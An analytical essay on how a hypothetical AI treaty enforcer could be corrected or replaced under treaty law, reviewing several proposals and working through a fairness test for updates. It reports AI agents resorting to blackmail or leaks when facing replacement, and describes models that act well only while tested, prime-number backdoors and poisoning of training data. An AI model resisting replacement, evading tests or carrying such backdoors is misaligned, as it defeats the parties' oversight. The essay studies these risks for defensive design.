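# Updating an AI treaty enforcer without renegotiating the treaty

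## What correcting an AI enforcer involves

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the states bound by a treaty have authorised to judge whether each of them complies, and to trigger consequences when one does not. No such system exists, and no treaty provides for one. The idea has some appeal because states are reluctant to accuse each other. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and observe that states have tended not to demand a special inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They would let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An AI enforcer would also judge whether the evidence shows a violation.

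Diplomacy in late 2026 is nowhere near setting up an AI treaty enforcer. At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls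 for safety cooperation*, 2026).

An enforcer that imposed penalties by itself would be hard to reconcile with either position. Still, the question of how to correct an enforcer arises before anyone builds one, because the treaty that creates it will also determine who may change it.

Suppose several states agree to limit the size of AI training runs, and their enforcer reads electricity records, chip inventories and inspectors' reports to find runs above the limit. One of the states, Party A, forecasts the weather on several thousand chips. This keeps the chips under a steady, heavy load for weeks, which from outside the building can look much like training a large model. The enforcer reports a violation. Party A has broken no rule, but Party B believes the report and starts to wonder why it should keep to the limit itself.

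This kind of ambiguity is inherent in regulating AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. The stakes are high because a state that trusts the enforcer may treat a false accusation as proof of a material breach. Under Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties, such a breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or terminate it.

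### What an update changes

An enforcer would most likely run on a language model, since treaties, declarations and inspection reports are mostly text. A language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on a vast set of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and software compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on narrower material, such as sample cases paired with the verdicts experts would give, which changes the weights again.

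The resulting model contains no written rules, so an engineer cannot open it and find the line that defines banned training. Whatever it has learned about banned training is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else.

Operators give the trained model its specific job by writing standing instructions and supplying reference documents, such as the treaty and a register of declared facilities. The model reads all of this again before each case, and its weights don't change.

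A **patch** changes only those words. Perhaps the enforcer accused Party A because the register omitted its weather centre, or because a sentence in the instructions equated any large, steady load with training. Engineers can correct the register or rewrite the sentence, and every party can compare the old wording with the new. If the patch doesn't work, they can restore the old text. But a patch may also have unintended effects. An instruction to give meteorological institutes the benefit of the doubt might make the model more lenient toward anything that looks scientific, and nobody can tell whether it has just by reading the instruction.

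**Retraining** changes the model's weights. It is necessary when the fault lies in what the model learned (its training cases may have included hardly any weather centres) and no wording of the instructions fixes it. Engineers would train the model on examples of weather computing labelled with the correct verdicts. But the same weights produce every verdict, so this training can also change how the enforcer interprets the records of a drug company or a university. Comparing the old and new weights would show the parties only billions of small numerical differences, which no lawyer or engineer can read as a rule.

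**Replacement** puts a newly trained model in the enforcer's place. The parties might choose it because the old model has a fault that retraining cannot fix, or because it has fallen behind the technology it polices. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months and conclude that inspection protocols would need continuous revision; the protocols of the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, have largely held since 1997. The new model may reach a different verdict on any case. The error rates that the parties had learned from experience with the old model also no longer apply, so they have to measure again the false accusation rate (the share of compliant acts judged to be violations) and the missed violation rate (the share of violations not found).

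Retraining can change more of an enforcer's behavior than a patch, and replacement can change more still, but a larger technical change does not necessarily matter more politically. Adding one line that tells the enforcer to count Party B's university computers as military ones would change the bargain between the states more than installing a new model that reached the same verdicts faster. Whether an update needs the states' consent depends on how it affects their obligations, and treaty law offers several routes depending on that effect.

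### Legal routes, from lightest to heaviest

Correcting an enforcer does not always require changing the law. If the treaty plainly exempts weather simulation and the enforcer accused Party A anyway, it misapplied a rule whose meaning nobody disputes, and a correction brings practice back in line with the text. The *Vienna Convention* has no article on errors of this kind, but its procedure for correcting mistakes in a treaty's wording, such as a mismatch between two language versions, may be a useful guide. Under Article 79, the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the original treaty, notifies the states of the proposed correction and sets a time limit for objections. If nobody objects in time, the correction stands, and the corrected text applies from the beginning unless the states decide otherwise. A treaty with an AI enforcer would have to state expressly whether correcting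 a fault also cancels the verdicts it produced.

Correction is harder where the treaty's text is unclear. Suppose the treaty limits "AI training" without defining it, and Party A's weather centre trains neural networks to make its forecasts, as some centres now do. The enforcer's verdict is then one possible reading, and the parties need to agree on what they meant. Under Article 31(3)(a), anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account a later agreement between the parties about its interpretation or application, such as a joint statement that forecasting networks fall outside the limit. Under Article 31(3)(b), they must also take into account later practice in applying the treaty, if that practice establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning. Years in which every party ran such networks openly, and none complained, might qualify.

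The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) contains the most detailed guide to these two clauses, a set of conclusions by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The General Assembly took note of the conclusions without making them binding, but they are influential, and several are directly relevant to an enforcer. An agreement on interpretation need not be legally binding, but the parties must know of the common understanding and accept it. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A decision by a conference of the parties can embody such an agreement if it expresses agreement in substance, whatever its form. Article 31 also applies as customary law, so it covers states that never ratified the Convention, including the United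 States.

The same conclusions also set limits, which matter more for the present question. Only the parties' conduct counts as practice under Article 31. It seems to follow that an enforcer's own verdicts, however many there were, could not change the treaty's meaning unless the states' behaviour showed that they agreed. The Commission concluded something similar about committees of human experts, saying that a party does not accept a committee's reading of a treaty just by staying silent about it. The parties also cannot stretch interpretation indefinitely. The Commission presumes that states which agree on a reading mean to interpret the treaty, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty. If the treaty explicitly says that every training run above the limit is a violation, including runs for weather models, then a patch that exempts weather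 models would not be an interpretation, even if everyone would welcome it.

For such changes, many treaties, including the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, have a technical change procedure, which allows annexes or methods to be altered without new ratification. Article 40 permits this because its rules on amending multilateral treaties apply only "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The procedure for updating the enforcer therefore depends on where the treaty specifies it. If the main text names a particular version, each replacement requires an amendment. If an annex names the version and lists the exempt uses of computing, the parties can adopt a new model or exempt weather forecasting through the technical change procedure. If the treaty says only that the enforcer shall be a system approved by the parties' conference, an ordinary conference decision is enough to replace it.

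Amending the treaty itself is the most demanding route. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and the rules for concluding treaties apply to that agreement too. Those rules do not require ratification. States may choose to consent by signature alone, and may apply an amendment provisionally until it enters into force. For limits on a technology as valuable as AI, however, most governments would probably want ratification, with whatever approval their legislatures require.

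When a treaty has many parties, Article 40 requires anyone proposing an amendment to notify all of them, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it, because a state's treaty obligations rest on its consent. For the same reason, under Article 34 a treaty cannot create duties for an outside state unless that state consents, and even an original party is an outsider to an amendment it has not accepted.

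If Parties A and B accept an amendment that exempts weather computing and Party C does not, the amended treaty applies between A and B. The original still governs between A and C, because it is the only version to which both belong. Party A's weather centre is then lawful under the treaty A shares with B but violates the one it shares with C, and a shared enforcer has to apply both judgments to the same building. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, and to the original in its dealings with C.

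Article 41 allows some of the parties to modify a treaty between themselves. Unless the treaty itself provides for this, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the treaty's purpose. An agreement between A and B alone to change what the common enforcer looks for would probably fail that test, because a limit on AI training protects C against A as much as it protects B.

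### Why the choice of route is hard

If every update had to be ratified, Party A would stay under suspicion until the slowest legislature approved the repair, possibly for a whole generation of AI. The negotiation would also spread beyond weather forecasting. A government that had always thought the training limit too low could demand a higher one in exchange for its vote, and Party B might be content to leave its rival's computers under suspicion.

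As a stopgap, the parties can agree to set aside the enforcer's findings on weather centres. Under the Commission's conclusions, a practical arrangement of that kind does not commit them to an interpretation of the treaty. It gives engineers and diplomats more time, but it also leaves a gap in enforcement, because a state could hide a banned training run in a weather centre.

Making updates easy creates the opposite danger, that whoever controls them, whether a secretariat, a company or the state that hosts the computers, could raise the amount of evidence the enforcer needs before it accuses one party and lower it for another. The treaty's text would stay as the legislatures approved it, and no one would have voted on the change. The safeguards in the law of treaties do not help much, because they apply to texts that states sign and conduct that states can observe, and diplomats and courts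 cannot see a change in the enforcer's weights. Labels also offer little protection, since a party that wants a favourable rule has an incentive to call it the correction of an error.

Before accepting an update, the parties need to know whether it repairs the fault and whether it changes anything else to one side's advantage. To check the repair, they can run the updated enforcer on the records of weather centres and see whether the false accusations stop. They should also include real training runs disguised as forecasting, because an enforcer that cleared anything resembling a weather centre would pass the simpler test. These checks cover a finite list of known cases, so they can't rule out a change that favours one side, which could be anywhere else in the enforcer's judgment.

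A sound repair benefits Party A because Party A was falsely accused, so the benefit alone does not prove that anything is wrong. The parties have to look for a one-sided shift, a change in how the enforcer treats one party relative to another that the treaty does not justify. To detect it, they would compare the enforcer's errors for each party before and after the update. Suppose the new version clears Party A's weather centre, as the engineers promised, but does so because retraining has made it less likely to flag any of Party A's government computers. Party B's weather centre, with the same chips and the same load, still gets reported, and a banned training run in one of Party A's ministries is now more likely to go undetected. Party A has no reason to look further once its name is cleared, so Party B has to find the change itself.

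## Proposals for AI bound by a treaty, and what they say about new versions

The proposals closest to an AI enforcer address updating in other arrangements: AI agents that each serve one state, a treaty that human officials enforce, and an institution that wants its AI to keep the same goals for millions of years. Only some of their solutions work for an enforcer that rival states share.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

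*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow orders loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. These agents are AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language and carry out a long task by themselves, using tools such as web search. If Party A told such an agent to start a banned training run, the agent would refuse, so Party B would have less need to watch every order that Party A gives its agents.

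Before it accepts a goal or takes a step, the agent writes out its reasoning. It looks for treaty provisions that the step might breach and works through the plausible readings of each. Where the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the step is to breach the treaty. If that risk is higher than the treaty accepts, the agent refuses and looks for another way to do the job. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and the law, lists the assumption that an AI can "reflect" on legality in this way as a technical gap. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves consider today's agents too brittle for the task and write with more capable ones in mind.

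Each of these agents judges only its own conduct, and its interpretation of the treaty binds nobody else, whereas an AI enforcer's interpretation can lead to sanctions on another state. Party A could update its own agents without asking Party B, which would only want proof that the new versions still obey the treaty. Updating a shared enforcer changes it for every party, whether or not the change suits them. However, keeping the AI current on the law takes much the same work in both cases.

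Under the Vienna Convention, interpreting a treaty means taking into account the parties' later agreements and practice. A model's weights contain no information about agreements signed after its training ended. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore think AI agents bound by a treaty would need either frequent retraining or a database of later agreements to consult, and they note that researchers have found the database approach promising. Adding an agreement to such a database would patch an enforcer without retraining it. If the parties agreed that forecasting networks fall outside the training limit, an official would only have to enter that agreement.

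The database helps only if the model uses it properly. Maas and Olasunkanmi report experiments in which the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which rests on what states do and what they believe the law requires of them. The models described the correct method for identifying it and gave plausible answers. The researchers then pressed them on how they had reached those answers and found that they had run a general literature search. The search drew in reports by non-profit organisations, but the method calls for evidence from states themselves. A model that works this way might find the new agreement in the database and give a newspaper article the same weight. Its written reasons could still look correct, so the parties could not rely on them to check whether an update had fixed the problem.

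Evidence of state practice is harder to protect than a list of agreements. The parties can keep the treaty's text in an authenticated repository, but the record of how states apply it is scattered across many websites and archives, and anyone can add to that record. Deeks and Hollis warn that a model's legal judgments may "turn more on the volume of that data than its origins". Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a collection of web pages and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day in 2025, probably to get them into the training data of language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time.

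That campaign spread political stories, but a state could use the same method to influence how the law is interpreted. Suppose Party B fills the web with commentary and forged government statements that treat the training of weather networks as banned. An enforcer that searches the web for state practice might then find Party A's weather centre in violation. Comparing versions of the enforcer would not reveal the cause, because nobody had updated it. If the material entered through training data instead, its effect would appear with the next retraining or replacement and look like an ordinary feature of the new model.

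Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest configuring agents to rely only on authenticated records of practice under the treaty in question. This would suit an enforcer too, because the parties could inspect the list of records and argue about each entry. A riskier idea of theirs is to count the agents' own decisions as state practice. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, which would form a body of evidence too large for forged records to outweigh. The treaty could also direct agents to look mainly to one another's practice, so that their readings converge.

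This depends on the law attributing an agent's conduct to the state that deploys it, and the authors concede that treating an agent's interpretation as the state's own legal opinion would be even more contentious. The idea fails for a shared enforcer because its verdicts are not state practice. It would also compound errors, since past mistaken findings against weather centres would become evidence for the next one.

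The agents may also disagree by design. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored the national interest when choosing among defensible readings of a text; government lawyers already argue for the reading that suits their employer. Parties might accept small differences between agents as normal, but they could hardly accept the same bias in an enforcer, because it would favor one side.

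The authors propose a court or arbitral body of human judges to settle unclear points, and the agents would follow its rulings. It could rule after an agent had broken the treaty, or consider hypothetical cases before any agent met them. If it ruled that running a weather model is not "AI training", engineers could add the ruling to the enforcer's reference documents, and no government would have to reopen the treaty. This seems the easiest part of the proposal to transfer to a shared enforcer, because judges would decide what the treaty means and engineers would only have to make the model apply it. But a ruling cannot correct a factual error. An enforcer that mistook the steady load of a forecast for that of a training run would still conclude that Party A's building was not forecasting, even after a ruling that forecasting is lawful.

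The tribunal's interpretations could also drift too far from what the states intended, or have come to intend, and every agent would follow them. The treaty behind the World Trade Organization formally reserved interpretation to a body of state representatives, yet the organisation's dispute panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting, and states later contested the Appellate Body's role. Maas and Olasunkanmi also see a benefit in judges who can change their minds, since the agents would otherwise be stuck with a text from one moment. If the drift went too far, they expect that states might withdraw and perhaps conclude another treaty, the renegotiation that the tribunal was supposed to make unnecessary. The parties could keep a power to overrule the tribunal by joint agreement, but a state that had gained from a ruling would have little reason to agree.

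Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how a treaty can ensure that agents keep following it across successive generations of models. They consider requiring the treaty-following agents that work on government AI research to make every future version comply. Those agents might need extensive network access and authority over the research. Most states would refuse to grant such powers, and granting them would be dangerous if the agents turned out to be faulty.

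Their alternative uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. All agents would regularly connect to a certified server, within a framework that prevents changes to certified models. The server could also audit agents at random by comparing their legal judgments with those of a certified third-party agent.

A lock that stopped Party B from tampering with an enforcer would also stop engineers from repairing it. The treaty would have to specify who may open the lock, on what evidence, and how to certify the next model, but the proposal has no procedure for any of this. The parties would also need proof that the locked model is the one running.

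### Changing a method and amending the treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that does assign these powers. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require states to report runs above 10^22. Human officials would judge compliance. Still, the drafters had to write rules for a technology that changes faster than states can renegotiate. If states added an AI enforcer, its model would probably count as one of the "implementation methods" that the text makes easy to change.

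The draft creates an agency with a Conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of 15 states and a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always sit on the Executive Council. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to change the training limits, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Secretariat proposes other changes to definitions and safeguards. If the Council can't reach consensus on them within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Two-thirds of the Council, or ten members, must attend, so six votes can be enough to pass a change. No state has a veto, and states outside the Council have no vote.

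Amending the treaty is far harder. Any party may propose an amendment under Article XIV, but a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 requires every party to accept an amendment, "with no negative votes", before it is ratified. Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the Council recommends to all the parties counts as approved unless one of them rejects it within 90 days. Either way, an amendment binds all the parties or none, so they avoid the differing obligations that the Vienna Convention's default rule can produce.

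Paragraphs 4 and 5 are hard to reconcile. If acceptance means that each state must say yes, paragraph 4 contradicts paragraph 5, under which silence is enough. The most sensible reading is probably that silence counts as acceptance once the Council has recommended a change. The phrase about negative votes supports this, since a silent state casts none. On this reading, however, a change to the treaty's basic purpose could bind a state whose legislature had not voted within three months, unless its government objected in time.

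Paragraph 5 might instead apply only to technical changes, as an almost identical rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But paragraph 1 already lets a Council majority make technical changes, and it gives no party a right to object. On this reading, a single state could use paragraph 5 to block those same changes.

Paragraph 1 has an uncertain boundary of its own. It defines amendments as revisions to the main body and Articles of the treaty, then lets the Council's majority change "specific definitions" relevant to seven of those Articles. The limit of 10^24 operations stands in the text of Article IV, so raising it fits both descriptions. Article IV expressly allows the Secretariat to modify the limit through the easier process, which ought to settle that case. The definition of an AI chip is less clear. The draft leaves its precise wording to an annex, and while Article XIV lets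 the Council change definitions, Article III gives the revision of annexes to the Conference of all the parties. (Even the name of that body causes trouble: Article III has it meet at least once a year, and Article XIV convenes "a Conference of the Parties" every three.)

Negotiators could fix most of this, but an AI enforcer raises a deeper problem. The draft reserves the hard route for changes to the purposes of the main Articles or to voting procedures. Retraining that made the enforcer harsher towards Party A would change neither, so six votes could install it. The draft does not require anyone to test beforehand how a new method affects each party. Party A could open a dispute, but the same Council would decide it. To leave, Party A would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Few states could credibly threaten to do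 that over a suspicious update.

The treaty's own limits might also obstruct repairs to the enforcer. The *Tentative Draft* counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, and it makes no exception for models that enforce the treaty. It would ban using more than 10^23 operations to retrain an existing model, or more than 10^24 to train a replacement. An exemption requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, so a government without enough votes to block the adoption of a new enforcer might still have enough to block its training.

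The institute's November 2025 revision, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), reduces the Executive Council to two initial members, the United States and China. A technical body may change definitions and methods, but either member can veto its decisions. Amendments take effect as soon as the two members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The revision drops the requirement of support from a third of the parties, the unanimity rule and the 90-day rule. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive, and they mention that it could add language like the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate route for technical changes.

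This version removes the contradictions by denying a vote to every state except the United States and China. It protects those two from each other fairly well, since neither could force through an update that harmed the other. But either could also veto a repair that cleared its rival, as Party B might want to do in the weather case. Other states, by joining, would consent to future amendments they could not vote on. The technical body must also pass all its information to Washington and Beijing, so they could examine a new enforcer more closely than other governments could. Neither would have much reason to veto an update that favoured them both at a third state's expense.

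### Letting the old version test the new one

Voting rules determine who may approve a new version, but the voters still need a way to find out how it behaves. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest using the old version to test it. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They mostly do not address whether anyone should build such an institution. In one of their examples, which is close to a shared enforcer, groups that disagree but accept a compromise could jointly design an AI to represent it and give that AI the power, including military power, to enforce it.

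Finnveden and colleagues worry mainly that an AI that keeps learning may end up with different goals, which they call value drift. If its goals are spread across the same habits of thought it uses for everything else, as human values seem to be, new facts and skills could alter them. They describe three signs of value drift.

- The new version's aims contradict the original values, which are written so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. An enforcer that reported weather centres although the treaty exempted them by name would show this sign.
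- A less informed version, given a short and faithful summary of the newer version's aims or reasoning, is confident that the newer one has departed from a rule that should have no exceptions.
- The verdict depends on something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments. For an enforcer, the nationality of a building's owner would usually belong here as well.

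To keep drift from spreading, the institution would store the original AI and start fresh copies of it whenever a decision was new or important. Each copy would learn only what it needed to judge the case. Several copies would hear the evidence in different ways, advise on how to brief the others, and then discuss the answer. For routine work, operators would keep resetting the AI to a state they had already tested. If a job required long experience, systems with less exposure to that job would supervise the AI doing it. They might not understand every action, but they could block a catastrophic one. If individual systems drifted at random, a majority vote among many systems would cancel out most errors.

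Much of this suits an enforcer. Frequent resets would stop its standards from shifting slowly over thousands of cases and would give the parties a fixed version to study. But the scheme treats the original as the standard of correctness, whereas states repair an enforcer because the original was wrong. A reset would restore the fault, and a majority vote would not remove it, because copies of one model share its systematic mistakes. If the old enforcer read a summary of how its successor treats weather centres, it might well conclude that the successor had gone astray, so a successful repair could produce the second sign of drift.

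The old version could still be used to check the new one on everything the repair was not supposed to change. If the two disagreed about drug companies or university laboratories, human experts could review those cases. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the institution could usually find the reason for such a discrepancy and modify the design. But their institution has a single set of goals against which to judge the reason, whereas Party A and Party B might disagree about which version was right.

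The authors would test the new system in simulated versions of the situations it will face, with more tests where the stakes are higher. A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. They answer that examiners at least as capable as the new system would spot any clue that gave the test away, and could design tests that leave it unsure. Examiners could also look inside the model for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested, which would be a warning. With good enough tools, they could change its beliefs directly and observe what it does when convinced nobody is testing it.

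This argument weakens when the successor is more capable than its examiners, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. An institution could avoid the problem by never improving its AI, but a treaty enforcer has to keep up with the technology it polices. They also hope that an institution could improve its AI in small steps, with several examiners using more combined computing time to check each decision of a slightly stronger successor. An enforcer that had fallen well behind would need many rounds of this to catch up.

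Another reason not to leave the examination to the old model alone is that it might resist being replaced, which would make it a poor judge of its successor. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement by an updated version, often against direct orders. The parties could reduce the risk by having human experts and unrelated models also mark the successor's examination.

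The other limit that Finnveden and colleagues admit is that examiners cannot produce some inputs. Some are too long, such as years of continuous operation, which would be very expensive to simulate. Others are easy to recognise but hard to generate. For example, a model can quickly check whether two large prime numbers multiply to a particular number, but finding those primes from the number alone can be practically impossible. A model could therefore behave perfectly until it read the two primes, and examiners who did not know them could never trigger the bad behaviour. Hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input is called a **backdoor**. If engineers loyal to Party B planted one while building the new enforcer, Party B could later include the two primes in an inspection report to make the enforcer overlook Party B's own violation.

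Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system whenever it meets an input known to be unprecedented, or using tools that reveal what the model is computing. An inspection report with two long numbers in an appendix might not look unprecedented, so an enforcer would depend heavily on those tools. They are uncertain how readable future models will be, but think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually make its AI highly transparent if it chose the AI partly for that quality and accepted large costs to analyse each system.

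## A worked example: testing whether an update favours one party

The parties can compare two versions of a model by giving both the same cases and counting the cases where their verdicts differ, even when nobody can read the model's weights. Suppose a treaty between Party A and Party B limits the size of AI training runs. Their enforcer judges 10,000 acts a year by each party, where an act is one month of computing at one facility. The treaty and all figures about it are invented.

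Party B reports that the enforcer may be overlooking training runs that Party A splits between several buildings, because many of A's data centres have one electricity meter per building and the enforcer considers each meter separately. The parties check the old verdicts against violations that inspectors later confirmed. The enforcer missed 30 per cent of A's confirmed violations and 10 per cent of B's. Engineers first try a patch, an instruction to add the meter readings together, but the model follows it unreliably. They then retrain the model on examples of split runs.

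### A correct repair can look one-sided

Suppose the retraining works, and the new version misses 10 per cent of each party's violations. For every 100 violations by each party, findings against A rise from 70 to 90, while findings against B stay at 90. Party A now faces almost 30 per cent more findings, although neither its conduct nor the treatment of B has changed. The 20 extra findings are correct and the treaty justifies them, so the update removes the old version's bias in A's favour, though A's diplomats could present it as a one-sided shift.

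An update that added five findings against each party would leave A's undeserved advantage unchanged, even though it would look more even-handed. So the parties need a baseline of test cases with agreed correct answers, rather than the old verdicts. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a new treatment works as well as an established one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, notes that such a trial means little without good evidence for the established treatment.

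### Who supplies the correct answers

Some cases have a reliable answer. Inspectors can run a forecast, or a training job of known size, at one of A's facilities and keep the records it produces. They can also reuse old cases that a later inspection settled. But staged cases tend to be tidier than real cheating, and the old cases exclude any that were never settled, so both sets leave out the hardest cases.

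The parties need experts for those, and experts can disagree a great deal. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012) covers 30 reviewers who judged whether patients had suffered an adverse event. By the study's estimates, the least sensitive reviewer recognised about 6 per cent of the events and the most sensitive 93 per cent. Pooling the votes was much more reliable. The probability that an event had happened was above 99 per cent when at least 14 of the 30 reviewers reported it, and below 1 per cent when nine or fewer did.

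These calculations normally assume that reviewers err independently, but government-appointed experts may not. If A and B each named 15 of the 30, either could reach 14 votes alone. A treaty panel would need neutral members, or a rule that a majority of each party's experts must agree.

Sometimes no panel could know the answer. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, discuss a blood test for cancer whose correct result may be impossible to observe, partly because the test changes what patients and doctors do next. Similarly, if A learns of an accusation and shuts down a cluster before inspectors arrive, nobody may ever find out what the cluster was computing.

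The panel's experts only have to settle the cases where the two versions give different verdicts, because cases where the verdicts match don't affect the comparison, whatever the right answer is. If some of the differing cases remain in dispute, the parties can score them twice, once with A's answers and once with B's. An update that passes both times is acceptable despite the dispute. If it passes only with one side's answers, the parties may well disagree about what the treaty prohibits, and testing won't resolve that disagreement.

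### Rival measures of equal treatment

Even if the parties agree on the correct answers, they still have to decide what equal treatment means. Suppose that, after the repair, violations make up 10 per cent of A's acts and 2 per cent of B's. For each party, 80 per cent of the enforcer's findings of violation are correct, and it misses 10 per cent of violations. Despite these equal rates, it wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of A's compliant acts and about 0.46 per cent of B's.

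A commits 1,000 violations a year, and the enforcer finds 900 of them. If 80 per cent of its findings against each party are correct, it also makes 225 false findings among A's 9,000 compliant acts. B commits 200 violations a year. The enforcer finds 180 of them and makes only 45 false findings among B's 9,800 compliant acts.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the relationship as an identity:

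false accusation rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of acts that are violations, c is the share of findings that are correct, and m is the missed violation rate. If c and m are the same for both parties but p differs, the false accusation rates must differ too. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any system that sorts cases into two classes.

Chouldechova examined a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. Because 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants in the data had reoffended,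 a rating that was equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each case a probability. For the enforcer, their three conditions are that a score of 70 per cent should mean a 70 per cent chance of a violation for either party, that compliant acts should get the same average score whoever commits them, and that violations should as well. All three can hold only if the enforcer predicts perfectly or the parties violate the treaty equally often. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because the enforcer must still predict almost perfectly or the parties must violate the treaty almost equally often. The theorem also covers human decision-makers, so handing the judgments back to inspectors would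 not remove the conflict between the conditions.

Party A could therefore complain about its higher false accusation rate, and Party B could answer that findings against A are as reliable as findings against anyone else. Forcing the rates to match can mean making more false accusations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups, in which 50 and 30 per cent of cases are harmful. With a threshold of 0.50 for both, 26.7 per cent of the harmless cases in the first group and 9.3 per cent in the second are wrongly flagged. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9 per cent, which makes the rates nearly equal but almost triples the number of harmless cases flagged in that group. An enforcer with such thresholds would accuse B on evidence too weak for it to accuse A.

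Error rates still seem a better measure of an update than the share of findings that are correct, which also depends on how often each party cheats. If A's violations fell from 10 to 2 per cent of its acts, with no change to the model or its error rates, the share of findings against A that are correct would drop from 80 to 42 per cent.

Error rates can also mislead because, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, a group's false positive rate falls when it gains harmless members, even if the number of false positives stays the same. Party A could exploit this by declaring thousands of office computers that no enforcer would mistake for a training cluster. The 225 false accusations against it would then be out of 18,000 compliant acts instead of 9,000, halving its false positive rate. The parties can prevent this by testing the old and new versions on exactly the same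 cases.

They can then measure a one-sided shift by calculating how much the update changes the false accusation rate for A and for B, and subtracting one change from the other. They do the same for the missed violation rate. In the repair, A's missed violation rate falls by 20 percentage points and B's does not change. The agreed answers justify this difference because the repair brings A's rate down to B's. That justification does not apply to cases unrelated to split runs, so the two changes should be nearly equal there.

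### Both versions judge the same sealed cases

The parties prepare a small set of split training runs to check the repair and a much larger set of cases that covers everything else. Each party contributes half the cases about itself and half the cases about its rival, because a party that chose all the cases about itself could pick easy ones. A secretariat then draws the test at random from these cases, with fixed quotas for universities, weather centres and other kinds of facility.

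The engineers do not see the cases in advance, because they could then train the new version to get those cases right. Each party publishes a digital fingerprint of its case files, a short code calculated from the files that would almost certainly change if the files were altered. The engineers publish a fingerprint of the finished model before anyone opens the cases, and the parties write down in advance how they will count the results. In *Poli-Bias*, a study of national bias in language models, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions. They fixed the analysis plans for two of their checks before collecting the data and kept fingerprinted records of every response.

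Both versions then judge every case. A verdict that changes from "compliant" to "violation" scores +1, a change in the other direction scores −1, and an unchanged verdict scores 0. A party's net shift is the average score across its cases.

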